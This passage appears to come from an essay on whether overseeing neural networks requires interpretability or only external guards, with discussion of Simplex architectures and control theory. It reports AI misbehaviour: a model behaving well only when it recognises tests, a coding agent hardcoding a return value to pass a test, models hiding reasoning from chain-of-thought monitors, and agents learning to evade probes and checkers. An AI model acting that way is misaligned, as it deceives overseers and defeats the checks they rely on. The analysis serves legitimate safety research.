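Some researchers doubt that anyone needs to untangle activations in this way. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons, the individual units of a network, already have one main function. Cammarata argues that early researchers blamed superposition for confusion that came from badly built networks and weak tools. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also find that people can describe neurons concisely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, recommend looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron they studied adds the name "John" both for the writer of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program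 John the Ripper. If neurons are readable, researchers can study the network itself instead of an autoencoder's approximation, which removes one source of error from the controller's model.

### Finding out what causes what

A list of variables does not include the relations among them, which researchers look for by tracing circuits. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model might have memorised the answer, or it might work out the state first. To find out, researchers run the question through the model, note which features are active, and calculate how much each one contributes to the features that come after it. In the simplest case, the contribution of feature i to feature j is

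fᵢ × wᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. The researchers drop the small contributions and draw the others as a diagram. Here "Dallas" activates "Texas", and then "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". They can test the diagram by replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the network. If the diagram is right, the answer should change to Sacramento.

Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues published a version of this method in 2025, and Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests it on a case where the researchers already knew the right answer. In the driving network, a circuit might connect a "pedestrian" feature to the brakes, which a probe can't do. But each diagram describes what happened on one input, and a controller needs relations that hold for many inputs.

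Steering is a way to find out how behaviour changes when the internal state changes. A researcher picks a direction v in the activations and adds some multiple of it while the network runs:

h′ = h + αv

A researcher can use an autoencoder to find a direction in a model's activations. Anthropic amplified the autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, and the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A researcher can also run two contrasting prompts, one that reads like a test and one that reads like real work, and subtract one set of activations from the other. Anthropic used a direction of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misconduct in tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic subtracted the direction for this recognition, misconduct appeared in about 8 per cent of cases.

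So steering gives the tester both information about how the process can change and a new control action. But a large α may put the network into a state that it would never reach by itself, and amplifying a feature doesn't always affect behaviour. Preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 suggests that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether amplifying it will have an effect.

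### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text is called a chain of thought, and anybody can read it without special tools. For example, a coding agent might write that a test checks only whether the total is 40, so the function can simply return 40. A reviewer who reads this before the agent edits the code learns something about the agent's current state and what it is likely to do next. The text is one of the model's outputs, so reading it is not interpretability in the sense used here, but researchers use it for the same purpose.

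Monitoring a model's written reasoning can miss computation the model doesn't write down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that this is a growing problem. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that monitors will increasingly have to read the activations directly.

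*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do so, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, which here records how much a slight change in each number at an earlier layer would change each number late in the network. The researchers average these tables over many pieces of text and use the result to translate a layer's activations into words that the model is disposed to use, whether or not it goes on to write them. On the Dallas question, the lens might show "Texas" at a middle layer even if the model wrote only "Austin". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in a text add noise to the average, and they get clearer readings by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that give poor readings.

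Other tools use a second language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. These tools are the easiest for a person to use, but Yogesh warns in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that the second model may invent the thoughts it is supposed to report. A controller who relies on such a tool needs to know how often this happens.

### Complete and partial understanding

Olah's programme set out to understand everything a network does, and some researchers, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, still have that aim. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a sketchy and sometimes misleading picture, whereas a proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks full understanding would help most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for instance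 that an agent is honest or that it is hiding its aims until it can act on them. Gao also expects deep knowledge to remain useful for future models, or at least to give some warning before a safety method stops working.

Gao suggests strict ways to test an explanation. Researchers can replace a feature's real activations with the ones their explanation predicts, or switch off everything outside the circuit they have identified, and see whether the network still performs as well. Gao says that every current method scores zero on the strictest existing tests, and that full understanding may be impossible.

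Nanda's team at Google DeepMind pursued the same goal but gave it up during 2025. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, says Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the project is "probably dead". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment doesn't reveal what the missing part normally does. Agents now work through many steps and use other software, which makes their algorithms far more complicated. Autoencoders never rebuild the activations exactly, and the team sees no sign that this error will disappear.

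The team now judges its tools by whether they help with particular problems. It measures this with proxy tasks, which have checkable answers and stand in for a problem that matters. In one, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and then ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. The team tries the simplest method first. Its main example is steering Sonnet 4.5, where a direction from a single pair of prompts worked at least as well as anything from an autoencoder, even though the researchers understood the model very incompletely.

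Anthropic's team has moved the same way. Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Work on complete accounts continues, and in 2025 it was the larger effort. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on the pragmatic approach and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering.

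Partial tools may stop working once developers rely on them. If developers train a model until a probe for deception detects nothing, they may have taught it to deceive in a way the probe can't detect. A commenter on Gao's post expects this to limit what partial tools can achieve and hopes that a fuller understanding would be harder to evade. Amodei also worries about training against interpretability tools. He wants developers to treat them as an independent check, like an exam whose questions the model has never seen.

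A partial tool can still give a controller some of the distinctions she needs. For example, steering an agent away from recognizing tests helps a tester find out whether its care would carry over to real work. Proxy tasks also produce error rates, which an adequate process model must include. But a collection of such tools gives her no assurance that she has thought of every distinction that matters.

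A complete account would give that assurance if a person could use it. Another commenter on Gao's post argues that nobody could, because an AI inherits much of the world's detail and no human can hold all of it. Gao might reply that a person could look up only the details relevant to one question. The commenter answers that this person would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network made the answer wrong.

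### Whether complex behaviour has a short description

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that there is an explanation of the kind researchers want. Like Yampolskiy, they see a conflict between accuracy and brevity. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. If someone could, a far smaller model could probably do the same job. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image showed a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

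Hendrycks and Hiscott think a summary that leaves out the details would be much less useful for safety. Much of a network's complexity handles unusual cases in which no simple rule works. A summary loses these cases first, and they are often the dangerous ones.

Rao's theorem supports their main point. But both the theorem and their objection concern describing everything the network does, and a controller needs only the part that bears on a hazard. The calculations by which a driving network recognises pedestrians may be impossible to summarise, but the remote operator needs a relation that fits on one line, "when the pedestrian feature is strong, the car brakes". Recognition can fail, but engineers can look for failures by comparing the feature with a second sensor, such as radar. Nobody could use the one-line statement to build a smaller network, because it doesn't explain how to recognise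 a pedestrian. So the terabytes of weights don't count against it.

The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because the one-line statement may have exceptions too. For example, the car might not brake when another vehicle is close behind. The operator doesn't need to predict every exception if she has a reliable sign that a situation is unfamiliar and can order the car to stop. A mathematician who commented on Gao's post asks whether there might be no single explanation for all the data, only separate explanations for different regions of it. An operator could manage with regional explanations if they covered the whole operating domain and she always knew which one applied.

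Hendrycks and Hiscott support looking inside networks, but they would begin with patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists begin with weather systems rather than molecules. They would use these patterns to detect and adjust traits such as honesty. They point out that an MRI scan also works at this level, showing which areas of a brain are active without tracing thoughts neuron by neuron. Their proposal resembles the probes and steering that Nanda's team favours, so their objection weakens the case for a complete account more than the case for partial tools.

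Their objection is also more serious for some networks than for others. The driving network can cause harm only through the steering, the brakes and the accelerator, so an engineer knows where to start looking. Almost any command from a coding agent could do harm in some context, and a hidden objective could influence every command. Most of the agent's network may therefore be relevant to a hazard.

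## The case that bounding behaviour makes one unnecessary

Some safety engineers think the controller doesn't need a model of the network's internals. In their view, she needs a model of the hazard and of the network's surroundings, and a simple device that can stop the network from causing the hazard. An easy case is a drone flown by a neural network inside a fixed block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can locate the drone, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. As long as both work, the drone stays inside the block whatever the network does, so nobody needs to know why the network steers as it does.

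Bloomfield and Rushby use this example and give the fullest argument for the view in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, last revised June 2025). For the worst failures of aircraft, and plausibly of driverless cars, engineers need a failure rate of about one in a billion hours. Testing alone can't establish this, since a single machine would have to run for about 115,000 years. Aircraft makers also rely on a nearly complete understanding of the design, which gives them grounds, before testing begins, to expect few faults. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for a trained network. Researchers have linked some concepts to groups of artificial neurons, but they think this is still some way from what is needed. They therefore argue that engineers should trust the network as little as possible and rely on components simple enough to understand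 and verify.

Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. They contrast it with a "trustworthiness" perspective, which tries to make the AI itself reliable through careful training and testing, and they see merit in both. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they more bluntly call the alignment of opaque AI systems an intractable problem and urge engineers to work on the safe use of AI instead of on safe AI.

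### How a guard works

The usual design goes by the name of Simplex. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it as a way to test new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems. It has a high-performance controller that nobody trusts, a simple backup controller, and a monitor, or guard, that decides which of the two is in charge. In the driverless car it would work like this:

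1. The network proposes an action, such as a path for the next few seconds.
2. The guard receives a description of the surroundings, including the positions and speeds of nearby objects. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the local model.
3. The guard applies general rules about how such objects move and how cars brake, which they call the domain model, and works out what would happen if the car followed the path.
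4. If the result is safe, the command goes through to the steering and brakes.
5. If it isn't, the backup takes over and brings the car to a safe state, for example by stopping it.

As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, the backup only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, so engineers can keep it simple enough to verify. It doesn't have to drive as well as the network. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) mentions versions of the design that treat the internals of both controllers as unknown.

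The guard's calculation can be short. If a car at speed v starts to brake after a delay t and then slows down at a rate a, it stops within a distance

d = vt + v²/2a

At 50 kilometres an hour, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a braking deceleration of a = 7 m/s² on a dry road, the stopping distance d is about 17 metres. The guard could therefore stop the car before it hit the pedestrian 20 metres away, whom the remote operator was too slow to save. On a wet road, with a = 4 m/s², d rises to about 27 metres, so the guard has to brake sooner. The guard needs to know the car's speed, the distance to the pedestrian and the grip of the road, but it needs no information from inside the network.

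The guard also has to act while the backup can still succeed. Engineers work out in advance the set of states from which the backup is sure to recover, and the network may act freely only within that set. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the network has little freedom if engineers can certify only a small set. The paper's system adjusts the set to current conditions while it runs, and it can switch between several backups. In tests on keeping a mobile robot on its path, the system stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults and when the main controller had learned by copying examples.

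Bounding a network's behaviour could be enough because a controller does not need to tell states apart if one action is safe in all of them. Without a backup, the operator of a self-driving car has to know whether the network will brake, because the two cases require different actions. If a backup can always stop the car in time, she can let the car drive on in either case. She still has a process model, but it represents the network only as something that may propose any action.

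### What the failure rates come to

Real guards sometimes miss things. Suppose the network proposes a hazardous action once in 1,000 hours and the guard misses 1 in 10,000 of these proposals. Hazardous actions then get through at a rate of

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

or once in 10 million hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is once in 300 million miles. By Bloomfield and Rushby's figures, drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once in every 100 million miles, and not every hazardous action kills someone. A mediocre network and a fairly good guard would seem to add up to a very good driver.

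But the calculation depends on the guard's miss rate for the particular proposals that the network gets wrong, which may be much higher than its general miss rate. Heavy fog, for example, can cause both to fail. If the two fail on the same hard cases, so that the guard misses 1 in 10 of the network's hazardous proposals, hazardous actions get through once in 10,000 hours, a thousand times as often as calculated. The guard might still perform very well on test cases chosen without reference to the network's mistakes.

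Even a small overlap greatly increases the system's failure rate. Suppose only 2 per cent of the network's hazardous proposals come from situations that are hard for both the network and the guard, and the guard misses half of those proposals. Then the system fails at least once in 100,000 hours on average, even if the guard catches everything else.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the multiplication "simplistic" for this reason. They know of no feasible way to show that two components fail independently, because engineers would have to observe extremely rare joint failures. They also see no strong reason to expect independence, since some situations are just hard to interpret. In San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the victim under a Cruise driverless taxi, which dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anybody's test cases had included this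 situation. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also warns that correlated faults are common in learned components, and suggests that using different kinds of algorithms or sensors can reduce them.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a guard of this general type. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that competitors Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are instead developing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo told Axios that purely "end-to-end" systems of this kind can't meet its safety standard at Waymo's scale. Axios notes that Waymo has a commercial interest in such standards, because its long head start makes them easier for it to meet.

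Waymo describes its guard as "AI-based", so it is not the simple, verified component that Bloomfield and Rushby want. It may also share some weaknesses with the network it checks. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), published by Waymo, describes a single part of the company's AI model that produces both the proposed paths and signals for validating them. If the guard relies on those signals, it could also miss a pedestrian whom the model fails to detect.

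Multiplying the two rates also brings the network back into the controller's model, because it requires knowing how often the network proposes something hazardous and in which situations. This information matters unless the guard can handle every possible proposal. The drone's boundary check comes close to doing so, because it depends on where the drone is and not on how it got there.

### Knowing that something works without knowing how

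The view has support from philosophers who think people can justifiably rely on a process they can't follow. Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2018) replies to Humphreys's account of epistemic opacity. They accept that nobody can check every step of a large computer simulation, but deny that this makes belief in its results unjustified. Under their "computational reliabilism", a researcher is justified in believing a result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true results. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A good cup of espresso from an unreliable machine is luck, but a reliable machine that makes one good cup will probably make another.

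The researcher needs some reason to think the process is reliable, and Durán and Formanek list four sources:

- **Verification and validation.** Researchers check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
- **Robustness.** Models with different structures agree on the result.
- **Track record.** Similar simulations have succeeded or failed in the past.
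- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this a weak source by itself.

They add that each source must be reliable in turn, and admit that they can't say where this chain ends.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the account to machine learning and warns that high accuracy is not enough. In one study, researchers trained a network to sort photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals, and it was right about 95 per cent of the time. Durán says this accuracy does not justify believing that someone is a criminal because of their face. The justification has to come partly from outside the network, including from scientific standards and knowledge of the subject.

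Durán counts an algorithm as reliable if it gives true outputs "most of the time". A driving network could meet that standard and still hit a pedestrian every week, so it is far too low for a car. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes the reasons that reliability provides as "defeasible", meaning that further information can override them. A guard can supply such information by showing that a particular output is dangerous. Reliabilism therefore supports the claim that people can rely on a network without knowing how it works, but engineers still have to decide how rare its failures must be and how to catch them.

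Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises people's moods. A randomised trial can establish that a treatment works even if the theory behind it is wrong. For many years surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return, and clinical trials later showed that the theory was wrong. By the same reasoning, a hospital should care more about whether a diagnostic network gives accurate answers than about whether anybody can explain them. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) reports that several writers think a preference for interpretable systems may reduce accuracy and amount to a "lethal prejudice", but it defends interpretable systems against this charge.

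The comparison with drugs is a good reason not to demand a mechanism in every case. But a doctor who can't explain how lithium works still knows a lot about its effects, including which dose is dangerous, and she measures the level in the patient's blood, which is a kind of guard. Lithium also stays the same from year to year, whereas developers often replace a network with a new version that may fail differently. And a trial with a few thousand patients is unlikely to reveal a harm as rare as the ones that matter in a car.

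Snover argues in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a blog post from March 2026, that it makes no sense to ask whether an AI model is safe, because safety belongs to systems and a model is only a component. Snover, a fellow of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, wrote the post after attending a workshop on Leveson's STAMP. One of the post's examples is a hard disk, which is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. A hospital that keeps its only copy of its patient records on one disk has an unsafe system, but the same disk can be part of a safe system that keeps copies in distant places. If all the copies are in Miami, a single hurricane can destroy them, which is another case of shared failure. Snover also describes a system that can output only "hot dog" or "not hot dog", however clever the model inside it is.

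This is a good reason to analyse the whole system, as Leveson does, but it doesn't mean engineers can ignore the component. Snover's own first instruction is to understand the flaws of the components. Disks come with published failure rates, but Snover admits that AI models come with nothing comparable, and that nobody can yet reliably detect when a model is about to make something up. So engineers still need a model of how the network fails, even if they can do without a model of how it works. Alexander (2026), who works on safety-critical systems at the University of York, likewise advises users in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* to build a wider system around generative AI to compensate for its errors. But Alexander thinks that letting generative AI directly control something like a car could be extremely dangerous, because almost none of the usual guarantees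 exist for it.

### The guard's own model of the world

A guard relies on its own model of the world. If that model is wrong, the guard will approve hazardous actions or block safe ones. Critics can therefore say that a guard only moves the need for an adequate model to another component.

For the car, the domain model is largely physics. Engineers know how braking distance depends on speed and friction, and they can verify a program that calculates it. The local model is harder, because the guard has to identify what is on the road, and often only a neural network can do this well. A perfect braking formula would not have saved the woman in Tempe if the guard had relied on the Uber car's changing classifications of her.

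A simpler guard can avoid this, for example by combining an automatic emergency brake with radar that detects obstacles without classifying them. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers could verify a guard like this but admit it would be crude. They cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing emergency brakes gave some protection against rear-end collisions and none against side collisions at junctions. A guard with AI perception could detect more hazards and respond more smoothly, but nobody could verify it to the same standard.

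Their solution is to use both in layers, as nuclear power stations do. A power station has a control system for normal operation, a second system that intervenes to keep the plant within safe limits, and a shutdown system on which the safety case ultimately depends. In a car, the main network might detect a cardboard box ahead and plan to drive over it. The simple backup would detect an unknown obstacle and brake hard. A middle layer, with its own AI perception, could detect the obstacle earlier and change lanes. Nobody has to prove that the middle layer is reliable, because it is there to make emergency stops rare enough to be tolerable. But emergency braking alone is not a sufficient backup, because the backup still has to cover every serious hazard.

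Nobody has written the domain model for the coding agent. Whether deleting a table of data is routine tidying or a disaster depends on who uses the table, whether a copy exists and what the company wants, and no equation covers this. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correctness is hard to specify and check for AI systems that write software. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a checkpoint for changes that AI agents try to make to a company's cloud systems. The checkpoint can ensure that every change goes through the required procedure, but its judgement of whether a change is a mistake is probabilistic, whereas conventional guards enforce formal limits.

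An agent may also learn to get past its checker. If developers reward the agent for changes the checker approves, training will favour those changes, including harmful ones the checker fails to recognise. Training would then produce the unfavourable case in the arithmetic, in which the remaining harmful changes tend to be the ones the checker misses.

One of Bloomfield and Rushby's replies is that engineers can sometimes check a product without knowing how it was made. Suppose a programmer specifies exactly what a payment routine must do. A verification tool can then compare an AI agent's code with the specification and return any errors to the agent, which tries again until the code passes. If the tool is sound, it doesn't matter that a neural network wrote the code. But the tool checks only the requirements that were written down, and those may be wrong.

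Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest changing the task until a simple guard is enough. A driverless shuttle bus that shares the street with pedestrians needs sophisticated perception, but one that runs on its own closed track doesn't. Similarly, the company with the coding agent could keep passwords out of the agent's reach and block every deletion until another program has copied the data. These guards require only a model of permissions and copies, which engineers already have. They would prevent both of the irreversible mistakes in the earlier example, but they would not catch an agent that had made the tests pass without doing the task.

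Bloomfield and Rushby would accept weaker assurance for mistakes of that sort. Many uses of AI don't put lives at risk, and a second, differently built AI system could review the agent's work. They want this check outside the agent's model, because safeguards inside it depend on the same picture of the situation and are likely to fail along with it. They also recommend planning for recovery wherever people can tolerate some failures. For example, a company can find a billing error and refund it later. But recovery isn't possible for every task the company might give the agent, and each restriction that makes the agent easier to guard also makes it less useful. An agent with no access to the live system, for instance, can't repair it at night.

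## Whether control requires a model of the controlled process

The pessimist's argument starts from Leveson's condition that a controller must be, or contain, a model of the process. Engineers who rely on guards reply that this model can leave out the network's internals. Several theorems in cybernetics and control theory help to establish what a controller has to know and what she can ignore, though none of them is about people who supervise neural networks.

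### The good regulator theorem

The best-known of these theorems comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. It concerns a regulator, which may be a person or a machine, that acts on a system to keep the outcome steady. Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's action and Z the outcome. The action and the state together determine the outcome:

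Z = ψ(R, S)

Each state has a fixed probability. Conant and Ashby measure the regulator's success by the entropy of the outcome,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and one bit if two outcomes are equally likely. An optimal regulator makes the entropy as small as possible. The theorem is that the actions of the simplest optimal regulator are a mapping of the system's states, R = h(S). In other words, the regulator always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's states seen through h.

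The proof has two steps. The first shows that all the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that one action led to z₁ and another to z₂. By taking one slightly more often and the other slightly less, the regulator could make the more common outcome even more common. This would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator could not have been optimal. The second step is to keep one action for each state and drop the rest. The outcomes stay the same, and the regulator is simpler, with exactly one action per state.

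To see what this requires, suppose the remote operator of the driverless car can let it drive on (action a) or order it to stop (action b), and that four situations are equally likely:

1. The car is on a railway crossing.
2. The car is in fast traffic with a clear road ahead, and a sudden stop would cause a collision.
3. The network has not registered a pedestrian ahead.
4. A camera has failed.

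Only a is safe in situations 1 and 2, and only b is safe in situations 3 and 4. The table compares three operators.

| Situation | Perfect operator | Operator who confuses 2 and 3 | Operator who is always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Railway crossing | a | a | b |
| 2. Fast traffic, clear road | a | a | b |
| 3. Unregistered pedestrian | b | a | a |
| 4. Failed camera | b | b | a |
| Unsafe outcomes | None | A quarter | All |
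| Outcome entropy | 0 | 0.81 bits | 0 |

An operator would need two bits of information to identify the situation exactly. But one bit is enough for perfect regulation, because she only has to know whether the situation requires a or b.

The operator in the middle column has a screen that shows only what the network has detected, so the clear road and the unregistered pedestrian look the same to her. Whichever action she takes when she sees an empty road, it will be wrong in one of the two situations. A quarter of her outcomes are therefore unsafe, and their entropy is

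−(¾ log₂ ¾ + ¼ log₂ ¼) ≈ 0.81 bits

Her screen distinguishes three cases, which gives her 1.5 bits, more than the perfect operator needs. The extra information doesn't help because it separates the wrong situations. By the test for an adequate process model, she may treat the unregistered pedestrian and the failed camera as the same case, because stopping is safe in both, but she must be able to tell the unregistered pedestrian from the clear road.

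### What the theorem leaves out

Conant and Ashby's theorem is weaker than the title of their paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." They point out that other regulators may succeed equally well without being models, but dismiss these as unnecessarily complex. For example, if a car has two equally good brakes, a driver who tosses a coin to choose between them is as safe as one who always uses the same brake, but the situation no longer determines her actions.

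Entropy is also a poor measure of safety, because it is zero for both constant success and constant failure. The operator in the last column of the table gets every decision wrong and still gets the best possible score, zero. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives a similar example, taken from Daniel Scholten, of a thermostat that reliably brings a room to 350°F (177°C). A safety engineer can avoid this problem by counting unsafe outcomes instead. The lesson about merging states still holds, since each situation the operator faces has only one safe action.

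The most serious objection is that the regulator need not represent anything. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. The proof assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, so a device that copies its input to its output would count as a model. A device that always gives the same output would also count, because a rule that assigns the same action to every state is still a mapping. If stopping the car were safe in every situation, an operator who always stopped it would satisfy the theorem without knowing anything about the car.

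*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. The theorem therefore gives Leveson's condition little support. She has better evidence in the accidents where a controller had a wrong picture of the process.

### When a controller has to remember more

Wentworth also repairs the theorem, by describing conditions under which a regulator really must carry a model. In this version the regulator first receives some information X about the system and stores a summary of it, M. Later it receives more information, which settles what problem it has to solve, and then it acts. There are four conditions:

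- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- The information arrives in at least two stages, so the regulator has to store some of it.
- Storage is costly, so the summary is as small as it can be without making any decision worse.
- The later information can pose many different problems. For any two different beliefs about the system, at least one of these problems has a different best decision.

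Under these conditions, M must contain exactly P(S | X), the probability of each state given the first information, but it can use any encoding.

Suppose one person sees which of the four situations has arisen and leaves a note for a colleague, who will act on it. If both know that situations 1 and 2 need one action and situations 3 and 4 the other, the note needs only one bit. But if the colleague may instead learn, after the note is written, that 1 and 3 need the same action and 2 and 4 the other, the note must identify the exact situation, which takes two bits.

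By this reasoning, the car's operator can manage with a smaller model than the engineer who reviews the coding agent. The operator repeatedly makes the same decision about whether to stop the car. The engineer may have to judge a change to a payment system one day and a change to access rights the next, and she doesn't know in advance which facts about the agent will matter. But Wentworth's result requires perfect decisions, which no human overseer makes.

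Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do without that assumption. They consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each consisting of up to n steps, and that succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. They prove that anyone who knew what this agent would do for each goal could work out approximately how its environment behaves. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

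√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

So the agent has learned a model of its environment, whether or not anyone built one into it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state of their environment.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action does not need such a model. An operator whose only job is to press a stop button is close to this case, but an engineer guiding a coding agent through a long project is not.

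Even a capable agent's model can have gaps. With n = 51 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most about 0.11 for a transition that happens half the time. The bound falls to about 0.007 for a transition that happens once in 1,000 times, but that is seven times the transition's probability. The agent could therefore believe that this transition never happens and still meet the theorem's standard of competence. Richens and colleagues note that agents may not have to learn rare transitions. In safety work, rare transitions are often the ones that kill people, so an overseer's success in ordinary conditions is weak evidence that her model covers them.

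### Modelling the disturbance

Control engineers have a more rigorous result, the internal model principle. According to Ruffini's *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), a controller that perfectly cancels a whole class of disturbances must, under suitable assumptions, contain a copy of whatever generates them.

A car's cruise control shows why. Let e be how far the car's speed is below the target. A steady uphill slope takes d off the speed every second, and the engine adds u:

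e′ = e + d − u

where e′ is the value one second later. Suppose the controller gives more power in proportion to the error, u = ke. The car then settles at e = d/k. With d = 1 km/h and k = 0.5, it stays 2 km/h too slow for as long as the slope lasts, because without an error this controller would supply no extra power. To remove the error, the controller needs a memory m:

u = ke + m

m′ = m + ge

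where g is a small positive number. The memory grows while the car is too slow and stops growing when e = 0, by which time m = d. From then on m stays constant, just as the slope does, so the memory is a copy of the disturbance. A disturbance that rises and falls regularly would require a memory that rises and falls in the same rhythm.

The controller's memory represents the slope, which is outside the car, and contains nothing about how an engine works. More recent designs also separate knowledge of the process from knowledge of the disturbance. *Data-Driven Output-Based Approach to the Output Regulation Problem of Unknown Linear Systems* (2026) describes a controller that doesn't need the parameters of the process, but its designer must know what kind of pattern the disturbances follow. According to *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (2026),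 if the designer gets this pattern wrong, regulation generally becomes approximate.

The classical principle favors engineers who want to model a network's surroundings instead of its insides, but it applies to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. Neural networks are not linear, and Ruffini says that no complete equivalent with the same guarantees is generally available for nonlinear systems.

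In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) examine a more abstract version of the principle and find some of its assumptions too strong. It assumes that the controller stops reacting to the process once the process has reached the target, which fails when there is noise because the controller has to keep making corrections. It also assumes that each state of the surroundings goes with exactly one state of the whole system, which they find hard to justify in practice. Without this second assumption, they can still prove that the controller models the whole system, including itself, but the model may be trivial.

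### Models that an observer can find in anything

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers every good regulator and not only the simplest. They count a regulator as good if there is a set of acceptable situations that it and its environment never leave once they are in it. Let x be the state of the regulator, y the state of its environment, and K this set. An observer can then interpret each state of the regulator as a belief about the environment:

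ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in K }

Suppose that, within K, a thermostat has its heater on only when the room is between 18 and 20 degrees. An observer can interpret "heater on" as the belief that the temperature is in that range. Virgo and colleagues prove that the beliefs an observer attributes this way always change consistently as the regulator receives new information.

Every good regulator can be said to have a model, but sometimes the model is trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer can therefore attribute only one belief to it, that the door is somewhere acceptable, and this belief never changes as a detective's beliefs do with every clue. Virgo and colleagues use cases like this to reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that anyone who designs a regulator must begin by making a model.

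The pessimist and the engineers who use guards can therefore agree that every successful controller has a model in this sense. They disagree about whether the overseer of a network can be more like the doorstop or has to be like the detective.

### Correcting errors and acting on causes

Whether control requires a model depends partly on whether the controller can be allowed to make mistakes. Conant and Ashby distinguish error-controlled regulation, in which the regulator reacts to a bad outcome after it has begun, from cause-controlled regulation, in which it reacts to whatever would cause that outcome. A cow uses both to keep its blood warm. If the blood cools, a centre in the brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. If icy air blows over the cow, its skin senses the cold and its body produces more heat before the blood cools.

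Conant and Ashby consider error control inferior because the regulator can act only after an error occurs, so some variation in the outcome always remains. A regulator that acts on causes can in principle prevent all of that variation.

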